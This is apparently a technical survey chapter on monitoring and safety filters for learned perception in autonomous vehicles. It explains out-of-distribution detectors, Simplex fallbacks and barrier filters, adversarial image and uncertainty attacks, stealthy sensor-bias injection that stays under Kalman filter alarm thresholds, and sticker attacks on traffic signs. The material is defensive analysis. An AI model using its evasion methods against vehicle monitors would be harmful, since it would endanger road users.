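An autonomous system can check its model of how people walk by watching how they move over the next second or two. On the road, it has no such check for a neural network that processes camera images, so it looks for signs that an image differs from the training images. It computes a score, such as the network's confidence or the disagreement in an ensemble, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold misses fewer unfamiliar images but raises more false alarms.

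Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested how well unfamiliar images could be detected by a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm. The network's ordinary confidence score failed to flag 34.7% of the images from another collection. Rescaling the scores and slightly altering each image before classification cut the misses to 4.3%.

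Even the better detector would be hard to use in a car, because unfamiliar images are rare. If they made up 100 of every 100,000 images, the detector would catch about 96 of them but also flag 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 images. Only 1.9% of its alarms would be correct, and at ten images a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

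Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the system acts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would begin about once in 8,000 images, or every 13 minutes. But an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next, and one missed detection also makes another more likely. Waiting for the third image also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres.

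A detector of unfamiliar images can also flag correct estimates and miss wrong ones. For example, a network may estimate the distance correctly in light snow it has never seen, or mistake a nearby child for a distant adult in an ordinary image that the detector is not designed to flag.

### SafeML in a line of vehicles

SafeML is a family of methods that compare live data with the training data using statistical distances. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects it to a safety model for a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader at short distances. A network reads speed-limit signs, and SafeML checks whether each image resembles the training images of the sign the network reported.

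The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into another. If two training pixels have brightness 100 and 120 and two live pixels have 40 and 60, the distance is 60. SafeML then draws repeated samples from the training data and calculates a p-value, the share of samples that are at least as far from the training data as the live image is. The published formula marks the image as unreliable if the p-value is 0.01 or less in any of the three colour channels. Up to 3% of familiar images would therefore raise a false alarm even if every p-value were exactly right.

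If the method compares only the distribution of brightness, as the paper's histograms suggest, it can detect that a sign is too dark but not that its pixels are arranged unusually. The misread sign shown in the paper was very dark.

The result of the check enters a Bayesian network, a graph that links uncertain quantities and updates their probabilities together. The network combines this result with the reported speed limit, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors to calculate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When SafeML flagged an image and everything else looked normal, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, at 54%, and the vehicle would fall back to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, "fully safe" could still be the most likely state after a sign was misread.

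Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten example cases. SafeML raised eight alarms, six for signs the network had misread and two for signs it had read correctly. They selected the cases mostly from the network's mistakes, so these examples do not give miss or false-alarm rates for ordinary driving.

The probabilities in the safety model also need checking. For a flagged image, the three most dangerous states have a combined probability of 88% when the vehicle is below the reported speed limit and 83% when it is above it. Speeding should not lower this probability, and improving SafeML would not correct this.

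### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

An unfamiliar image matters most when it undermines something that the safety argument relies on. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore propose monitoring the assumptions of the proof directly. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its proof assumes that the vehicle

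- is in a state that the proof covers,
- moves as the model predicts,
- measures its distance and direction to the pipeline within set limits,
- measures the distance to obstacles within set limits,
- never misses an obstacle, and
- never reports one that is not there.

The first three assumptions always matter. If the vehicle detects an obstacle, the distance to it and the possibility of a false detection also matter, but a missed detection does not. If it detects nothing, the only other concern is a missed obstacle. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions avoids needless alarms. The formula printed in the paper swaps missed and false detections, contrary to the paper's own explanation. A monitor built from it would check for the wrong error in each case, so engineers have to verify the monitor's logic too.

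*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) turns such logic into a single probability. If two assumptions must both hold, the simplest method multiplies the monitors' confidences, so 90% confidence in each gives 81%. The true probability could be from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the failures coincide. Dependence matters more when safety needs only one of two sensors to work. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 99%, but if both fail in the same murky water, it could be as low as 90%.

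Taking a weighted average of the monitors' confidences is riskier than multiplying them. If one monitor reports 100% confidence that its assumption holds and the other reports only 10%, the product is 10% but an equally weighted average is 55%.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on how far the combined confidence can overstate the truth, but these limits are loose for middling values. If each monitor's confidence is always within 5 percentage points of the correct probability, a product of 95% guarantees that both assumptions hold with at least 81% probability, while a product of 55% guarantees only 25%. The proof also requires the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known.

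They tested the methods on simulations of the mountain car and the underwater vehicle. In each system, one monitor checked whether the proof covered the state, and the other checked whether the system moved as modelled. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

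| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The last two methods learn from recordings in which both monitors ran together, while the product needs none. A broken assumption was a good warning in these tests, because when an assumption was broken, the mountain car stayed safe in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%. But the scores do not give miss or false-alarm rates, which depend on the threshold that engineers choose. Even at a score of 0.82, many unsafe cases receive more confidence than safe ones, so these monitors seem better suited to triggering mild precautions than to deciding alone whether to make an emergency stop.

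### Slowing, handing over and switching

Slowing down is usually the cheapest response, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time to resolve the doubt.

Handing control to a person takes longer. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 15 m/s travels 75 metres in the meantime, more than three times its stopping distance. A handover can therefore work for a fog bank that the car detects far ahead, but not for a pedestrian at 30 metres. The crash in Tempe also showed that a human backup helps little when the person has stopped watching.

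In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems, a capable but unverified controller normally operates the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. In the running example, it must happen before the pedestrian is within 23.6 metres, plus a margin for error in the measured distance.

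A verified brake controller cannot avoid a pedestrian the camera network has missed. Perception Simplex therefore adds a separate obstacle detector that uses lidar and geometry and has no learned components. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

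Suppose that k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a child 1.2 metres tall up to 50 metres away, but an object half a metre high only up to 15 metres. To be sure of stopping for the lower object, the car must drive no faster than 11.4 m/s, the speed at which its stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/14, is 15 metres. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that the obstacle is not moving towards the car. The second assumption excludes many pedestrians.

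This protection makes the car cautious. Bansal and colleagues simulated an obstacle in the next lane that the learned system had missed. The learned system alone finished all ten runs because the obstacle was not in its way. Perception Simplex had no lane positions, so it braked to a halt in most runs and finished one of ten. The new version, Synergistic Simplex, takes lane positions from the learned system and releases the throttle without braking for obstacles in the next lane. It finished seven of ten. When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, the learned system alone hit it in every run, while both Simplex versions stopped every time.

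Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane positions are an acceptable exception, because lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection and a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. They prove that the original guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection fails.

The argument is weaker when both functions fail together. Suppose a lane error has a 10% chance of causing unsafe driving, a missed obstacle has a 90% chance, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both errors occur, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 91% without a safety layer, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with the new version. Whether the added risk is marginal, as they say, depends on how often the two functions fail together. Joint failure is plausible in their test, because one network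 computed both outputs from the same camera and lidar data.

### A filter with a margin for uncertainty

A Simplex switch replaces the planner's command completely. A control barrier filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. It uses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. In the running example, h can be the number of metres to spare,

h = d − 0.5v − v²/14,

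where d is the distance to the pedestrian and v the car's speed. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

with α a positive constant. The spare distance can then shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

For a stationary pedestrian, d falls at the rate v. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − (0.5 + v/7)u. With α equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes

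u ≤ (h − v)/(0.5 + v/7).

This assumes the command takes effect at once and reserves 0.5v for the brake delay. At 15 m/s and 30 metres, h is 6.43 and the limit is −3.2 m/s². The filter accepts any command that brakes at least that hard and replaces a weaker one with −3.2 m/s².

Uncertainty enters in two places. The pedestrian may be closer than reported, which lowers h, and may be walking towards the car, which makes h fall faster. With the conformal bound of 3.8 metres from the earlier example and a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s, the condition is

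u ≤ (h − 3.8 − 1.5 − v)/(0.5 + v/7) = −5.2 m/s².

The filter also needs at least one permitted command to exist. If the pedestrian might run towards the car at 4 m/s, the car would have to brake at 7.2 m/s² once the spare distance is used up, which is more than its brakes can deliver.

In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) derive both margins from a Gaussian process, for machines whose structure is known but whose stored energy has to be learned from data. One margin covers uncertainty in the value of h. The other covers uncertainty in its rate of change and equals λ times the standard deviation of dh/dt, where λ = √(2 ln(1/η)) and η is the permitted failure probability. For η = 5%, λ is 2.45, so a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s in the pedestrian's speed would give the 1.5 m/s margin used above.

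If each margin has a 5% probability of failing, the system stays safe indefinitely with a posterior probability of at least 90%. The guarantee can last indefinitely because the unknown function never changes and the theorem includes no random disturbances. The formula for λ covers a single state, so a guarantee for all states needs a larger value. The formula is also meant for a system with two state components, and with four, the same λ would contain the true motion with a probability of only 80%.

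Leung and Paré tested the filter in simulations of a weight on a spring, using a model learned from about 20 noisy measurements. Violations became more frequent as the permitted failure probability increased, and rarer with more data. They have not yet tested the filter on hardware.

*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that assumes no particular distribution for the disturbances. At each step, the filter requires the next value of h to be at least (1 − γ) times the current one, with γ between 0 and 1. For each command, one model predicts the margin by which the system will meet this requirement, and a second estimates a lower limit for the true margin. The controller then subtracts a conformal correction, based on past errors, from the lower limit. If the lower limit is 0.4 metres,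 the command passes with a correction of 0.2 metres but fails with one of 0.5 metres.

The intervals can be wider on one side than the other and can vary with the state, which should avoid needless braking. As printed, however, the method learns the size of past errors but not their sign. The lower limit then cannot fall below the nominal prediction, and the conformal correction has to provide the whole safety margin. Zhou and colleagues update the correction with adaptive conformal inference, so the filter, like that method, controls only the long-run average miss rate.

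### When stopping is the dangerous choice

An emergency stop can endanger people in the vehicles behind. Suppose a car on a freeway at 30 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² because of a false alarm, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The gap between them shrinks by 45 metres, which is more than many drivers leave. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind responds as before, the gap shrinks by about 3 metres. Gentler braking is therefore much safer after a false alarm, but it may be too weak to avoid a real hazard.

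Whether to brake depends on the probability p of a collision if the vehicle does not. Braking is worthwhile if p times the harm from that collision exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from a needless stop. On an otherwise empty road, hitting a pedestrian might be 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, so braking is worthwhile when p is above about 0.1%. On a busy freeway, where the stop could itself cause a crash, the ratio might be only 20, which raises the threshold to about 5%. An alarm that is usually false can therefore justify hard braking on the empty road but not on the freeway.

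Stopping is dangerous in some places, such as on a railway crossing or in a tunnel with a fire, even if the car brakes gently. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all, so it needs a simpler autopilot or a pilot to take over, or a place to land. For such systems, engineers have to verify a fallback for every phase of operation rather than rely only on stopping when the model is unsure.

Excess caution can also weaken safeguards. Uber added its one-second braking delay, part of what went wrong in Tempe, because of false alarms. Engineers may similarly weaken a monitor that raises many false alarms, and human operators learn to ignore it.

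### What the standards require

Standards and guidance already call for some monitoring, mostly in general terms. ISO 21448, an international standard since 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions are inadequate even though nothing is broken, as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It requires manufacturers to look for such conditions before release and to have a process for monitoring vehicles in service, but it does not prescribe a detector for unfamiliar images.

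ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It covers safety measures during operation as well as development. As a "publicly available specification", it has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO must review it within three years.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which performance is guaranteed and whether outputs stay within their limits, and to inform users when either does not. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

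ED-324, also known as ARP6983, is a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International on developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft when EASA opened that consultation, so it imposed no monitoring requirements at that point. Its planned first edition covers only components that stop learning before they enter service.

None of these documents sets a single miss rate for all monitors. Engineers must derive the rate from the hazard, then show that the monitor achieves it. If a camera network dangerously misjudges a distance once in 10,000 encounters, and the safety goal allows one undetected misjudgement in a million, the monitor must catch at least 99% of them. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch all of 299 real misjudgements, and collecting that many would take about three million encounters.

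## Adversarial inputs: when errors are chosen by an opponent

A monitor that catches 99% of a camera network's ordinary misjudgements may catch none of those that somebody has designed to escape it. An adversarial input is an input that a person has changed on purpose to make a learned component err. In the usual formal version, the opponent starts with an image x whose correct answer is y, and looks for the changed image x̃ that

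maximises L(f(x̃), y) while ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the network, L is its loss and ε is the largest change allowed. Researchers measure the change either as the largest change to any pixel or as a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

A threat model sets out what the opponent wants, knows and can alter. The opponent may want to hide a pedestrian, make the network detect one who isn't there, or falsify the network's confidence. The opponent knows the network's weights in a white-box threat model but not in a black-box one, where they often develop the attack on a similar public network and hope it transfers to the target. A defence covers only the opponents in its threat model, so a guarantee against slight changes to every pixel does not cover large changes to a small area, such as those made by a sticker.

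### Random noise, natural shift and deliberate choice

Suppose part of an image has 10,000 pixels, and changing one pixel by one brightness level out of 255 moves the distance estimate by 0.001 metres, up for some pixels and down for others. If every pixel changes by one level in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the change in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1 metres. If an opponent chooses the direction for each pixel, all the effects can add up, moving the estimate by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 metres. That is more than the 6.4-metre margin in the running example, which random noise would use up only with an error of 64 standard deviations. Real networks are more complicated, but the arithmetic shows why a test with random noise is a poor guide to the effect of deliberate changes of the same size.

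Natural shift can alter an image far more than noise does. Fog, for example, changes almost every pixel. But unlike fog, an opponent can tailor changes to the network's weights and adapt them when engineers retrain the network.

A low error rate also offers less protection against an opponent. If a network badly misjudges one image in a million, someone who tries random images at 1,000 a second will find a failure in about 17 minutes on average. A search that follows the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss, is usually much faster. The opponent can then present the same image to every car with the same software, so the failure rate on the road depends on how many cars the opponent can reach rather than on the original one-in-a-million rate.

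### Do Bayesian networks resist attack?

An attack pushes an image away from the training data, so we might expect the networks in an ensemble or a Bayesian posterior to disagree about it. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) went further in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, giving a theoretical reason to expect gradient-based attacks to fail altogether.

Their argument starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data, a large enough network fits every image on that surface perfectly, so its loss can slope only in directions that leave the surface. The data do not determine the slope in those directions. For every network whose loss slopes one way, there is an equally probable network that agrees with it on all real images but whose loss slopes the opposite way. Averaging over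 the posterior cancels these slopes, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a very large and fully trained network, the exact posterior and an uninformative prior. Even then, a zero slope does not make an image safe. The function x² has zero slope at 0 but rises on both sides, so a search that does not rely on the slope could still find an error.

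Carbone and colleagues also tested networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and reported that two common gradient attacks failed. The 2022 follow-up *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* reported that Bayesian networks were also substantially more robust to attacks that do not use gradients.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code, corrected it, and repeated the digit tests. The table gives accuracy under attack.

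| Method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One gradient step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 40 gradient steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One gradient step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | 40 gradient steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The original code averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient for their averaged prediction. Very large raw scores caused numerical overflow, which turned many gradients into zeros. The code also converted scores into probabilities twice. The attacks had failed largely because of these errors. Feng and colleagues dispute the evidence that the theorem describes networks of practical size, but not the theorem itself.

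They then trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods on digits, clothing and small colour photographs. Under the 40-step attack, no Bayesian network classified more than 7% of the images correctly, and ordinary networks scored about the same. These were white-box attacks at the strengths researchers usually use, but Bayesian networks had no significant advantage under weaker attacks either.

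A network that fails under attack could still be useful if its uncertainty rose when it was attacked. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, perfect detection scores 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detection 12.5%. On the colour photographs, three Bayesian methods scored about 20% against an attack that first changed the answer and then lowered the uncertainty, because they were rejecting clean images before attacked ones. With random noise of similar size in place of the attack, the same networks scored about 99%, because they still classified the noisy images well.

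Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did somewhat better, with 60% on digits and 41% on clothing, but it is too slow for large networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) found that evidential networks are also vulnerable. Under attack, their uncertainty no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, even when the attack targeted only the answer.

High uncertainty can therefore expose an attacker who did not try to keep it low, but low uncertainty is no evidence that an image is genuine. The theorem may still hold in its limit, but the tested networks do not approach that limit, so car designers cannot rely on it.

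### Attacks that falsify only the confidence

An opponent can also change the stated uncertainty without changing the estimate. Suppose the camera network estimates a distance of 30 metres with a correct standard deviation of 5 metres, and an attack lowers the stated standard deviation to 2 metres. The calculated probability of an overestimate larger than 6.4 metres falls from about one in ten to one in 1,500, so the car keeps its speed. A check that looks only for sudden changes in the distance estimate would miss this attack.

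*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes such an attack on image classifiers. The attack makes the network more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones without changing any answer. The changes to the image can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because they do not have to move it across the boundary between two classes. This attack requires the correct labels, unlike the one Feng and colleagues used to lower uncertainty.

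*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that cause overconfidence from those that cause underconfidence. Underconfidence can also be dangerous, because an opponent could use it to make a car brake on a busy freeway or to raise so many false alarms that engineers weaken the monitor.

Training a network to resist attacks on its answers does not fully protect its confidence. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that a confidence attack could increase such a network's expected calibration error by half, from 9.03 to 13.54. Safety tests therefore have to attack whatever quantity the car acts on, including the standard deviation if it sets the safety margin.

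### A steady bias that passes the filter's test

A Kalman filter usually checks its readings using the normalised innovation squared (NIS), with a threshold high enough to allow for ordinary noise. An opponent who controls a sensor can therefore add a small, steady bias without pushing the NIS over that threshold.

Once its variance has settled, the filter from the running example has a gain of 0.15, and its innovations have a standard deviation of 3.3 metres. If false readings make every innovation 1 metre too large, each step adds about 0.15 metres of error to the estimate, and the next prediction carries that error forward. After 42 images, or 4.2 seconds, the estimate is 6.4 metres too long. The share of readings above the 95% limit has risen only from 5% to 6%.

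Summing the signed innovations detects a steady bias better than NIS does, because the bias accumulates while noise partly cancels. But after 42 images the total bias would be only about two standard deviations of the noise, and a slower attack would be harder to notice.

The error can grow without limit only if the system carries past errors forward without shrinking them. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves this for a bias that shifts every innovation by the same amount. Position errors persist in this way because nothing in a car's motion corrects a wrong position estimate. If a quantity naturally returns to a resting value, as a weight on a damped spring does, the error levels off.

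A fixed bias in the readings can be hard to detect too. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) simulates a carefully chosen bias that set off the alarm when it began, but the test statistic quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. A monitor that discards brief alarms as noise would miss the only warning. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) notes that false satellite positioning signals can also lead ground vehicles and drones off course before anyone detects the attack.

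Another sensor provides a distance estimate that does not depend on the falsified readings. If the camera's estimate has drifted to 36.4 metres and a radar measures 30, the car can detect that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. It can act on the shorter distance, but anyone able to falsify either sensor could then make it stop. With three sensors, the car can use the middle value. If two accurate sensors measure 29.9 and 30.2 metres, no false third reading can move the middle value outside that range.

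Comparing redundant sensors works only while the opponent controls a minority of them. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes false data that preserve the normal distribution of the combined innovations, so the usual test raises an alarm no more often during an attack than without one. Three cameras also provide weak redundancy, because one misleading object can cause errors in all of them. Engineers also have to compare the sensors before the filter's gate can discard the uncompromised sensor's readings.

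### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacks. At each training step, the software searches for the permitted change that most increases the loss on each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Feng and colleagues conclude that, among defences without a formal proof, only adversarial training has held up against stronger attacks.

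*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. On small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust network classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The best ordinary network scored 99.5% on clean images. Part of this difference comes from the design of the networks, but the robust networks on this benchmark still scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

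The results are worse on harder tasks. When classifying photographs into a thousand classes, the 30 robust networks averaged 73% accuracy on clean images and 47% under attack, although the attack could change each pixel by only 4 levels.

A car mostly encounters images that nobody has attacked, so a robust network's lower accuracy on these clean images matters. The most robust network gets 6.4% of them wrong, almost 13 times as many as the best ordinary network. If attacks always fool the ordinary network, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of images are attacks. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally harmful, whereas an opponent would choose the dangerous ones. It still suggests using a robust network as a second check on the ordinary one, not as a replacement.

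The 75% figure also comes from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it. A worst-case proof would rule that out, but such proofs are difficult for large networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. It treats the network as a black box, and its guarantee holds for any attack within a stated size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise.

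Suppose the question is whether a pedestrian is within 27 metres, and the network answers "yes" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. An opponent now shifts the image by δ. Of all networks with the same p, the easiest to fool is one whose "yes" region ends at a flat boundary directly in the path of the shift. Only the noise along that path then matters, and it follows an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. Since a share p of the copies falls on the "yes" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The shift brings the image closer to the boundary, and the share of "yes" answers falls to

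Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half, so the most common answer stays "yes", as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Every other network with the same p is at least as hard to fool, so the radius R is valid for all of them.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, but the failure-free formula from road testing gives a lower limit. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, then with 99.9% confidence

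p ≥ 0.001^(1/1000) = 99.3%.

Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so noise with σ = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, certifies a radius of 0.25 × 2.46 ≈ 0.62. The radius grows slowly with the number of copies, reaching only 0.95 if 100,000 copies agree. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides details that the network needs.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on photographs in a thousand classes. The last column gives the share of images that the smoothed network classified correctly and certified to the stated radius.

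| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Each certificate used 100,000 copies and took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. An answer without a certificate needed 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the method gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An opponent can cause more close votes, so the car needs a safe response when it gets no answer.

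### Conformal bounds under attack

A conformal bound assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, and an attacked image is not. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for changes up to a chosen size ε. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) does this with a neural network verifier.

In the first, the verifier calculates the largest error that any permitted change could cause on each calibration image, and engineers rank these worst-case errors instead of the ordinary ones. The worst-case error on a new image is exchangeable with those in the calibration set, so it stays within the bound with the chosen probability. An actual attack can't cause an error larger than the worst case. In the second, engineers keep the ordinary calibration and run the verifier on each new image, which takes more time on the vehicle but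 lets them change ε without recalibrating.

In the earlier example with 99 calibration images, the 95% bound on the overestimate was 3.8 metres. If no permitted change can add more than 1 metre to any error, the robust bound is at most 4.8 metres. A pedestrian at a reported 30 metres is then at least 25.2 metres away with 95% probability, and the car can still stop. If a change could add 3 metres to every error, the lower limit would be 23.2 metres, and the car would have to slow down.

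Jeary and colleagues tested the method by predicting the total reward that simulated agents would collect. With a 90% coverage target and the strongest attack in one task, ordinary intervals covered 74.5% of cases. The robust intervals covered 96.6% to 98.5% but were 64% to 74% wider.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels for each image. On small colour photographs with ten possible labels, a weak attack reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction only from the 90% target to 87.8%, while the robust methods increased the average set from 1.7 labels to between 4.5 and 5.0. The verifier can prove only a loose limit on how much damage an attack could do, so much of this increase protects against attacks that may not exist.

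Smoothing can replace the verifier and handle larger changes. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number of noisy copies from as many as 10,000 to about 150. At 20 milliseconds a copy, running 150 in sequence would still take 3 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 45 metres. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this computation by using a network whose output can change only at a known maximum rate. This method takes hardly longer than ordinary conformal prediction, but engineers have to build and train the network for it.

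Several guarantees in this field have needed correction. The first robust conformal method estimated its smoothed scores from random samples without allowing for sampling error. After later researchers corrected this, the prediction sets in Jeary and colleagues' tests grew to include every label. Massena and colleagues found a separate mistake in an early guarantee for ordinary conformal sets under attack, and the same mistake in a 2024 paper. A safety case that relies on such a theorem should include an independent check of the proof.

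A robust guarantee also protects only against the attacker's goal assumed in its threat model. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) acknowledges that an opponent may try to enlarge the prediction sets instead of making them exclude the true label, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that does so. If such an attack adds "pedestrian" to the set for every roadside object, a cautious car will hardly move.

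### What a certified radius leaves out

A certified radius limits the total change in pixel values, so it poorly matches the changes that people and weather make to a scene. If a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels of a greyscale image and changes each by half the brightness range, the length of the change is 0.5 × √2,500 = 25, about 40 times the radius of 0.62 calculated above. Dimming 10,000 pixels by 5% of the brightness range, as a passing cloud might, gives a length of 5, about eight times the radius.

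Neither change necessarily fools the network, but the certificate does not cover either. Cohen and colleagues prove that normal noise cannot certify anything beyond a ball of radius R if engineers know only the network's answers to noisy copies. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes. Engineers would still have to describe rain, shadow or a sticker as a mathematical region, and network verification has the same difficulty with "every image of a pedestrian".

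Certificates that cover small changes are more useful against an opponent who can alter the digital image between the camera and the network. An opponent on the street can instead make a large change to a small area and rely on people to mistake it for dirt or graffiti.

### Stickers on real traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system under real driving conditions. But success on one car does not show how common the weakness is.

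Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Each could recognise stop signs, 25 mph signs or both, which gave five functions to test. They recreated three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from recognition systems, developed each on two public networks and drove the cars past signs with the stickers on them.

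Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between networks. One of the two successful attacks had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so this car was easier to fool with that attack than the academic networks were.

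The overall rate is probably low partly because three of the cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute and cleared it only after passing its location. A hiding attack must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 35% of approaches. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear. With only a 10% chance of working at each moment, it succeeds on 65% of approaches. Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some published hiding attacks fall from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less when the calculation includes this memory.

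The test was limited to cars driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Three failures in three runs are also weak evidence, because an attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about once in 20 tests. The cars only displayed signs to a driver, so the study did not measure whether a driverless car would have run the stop sign.

### Robots that follow written instructions

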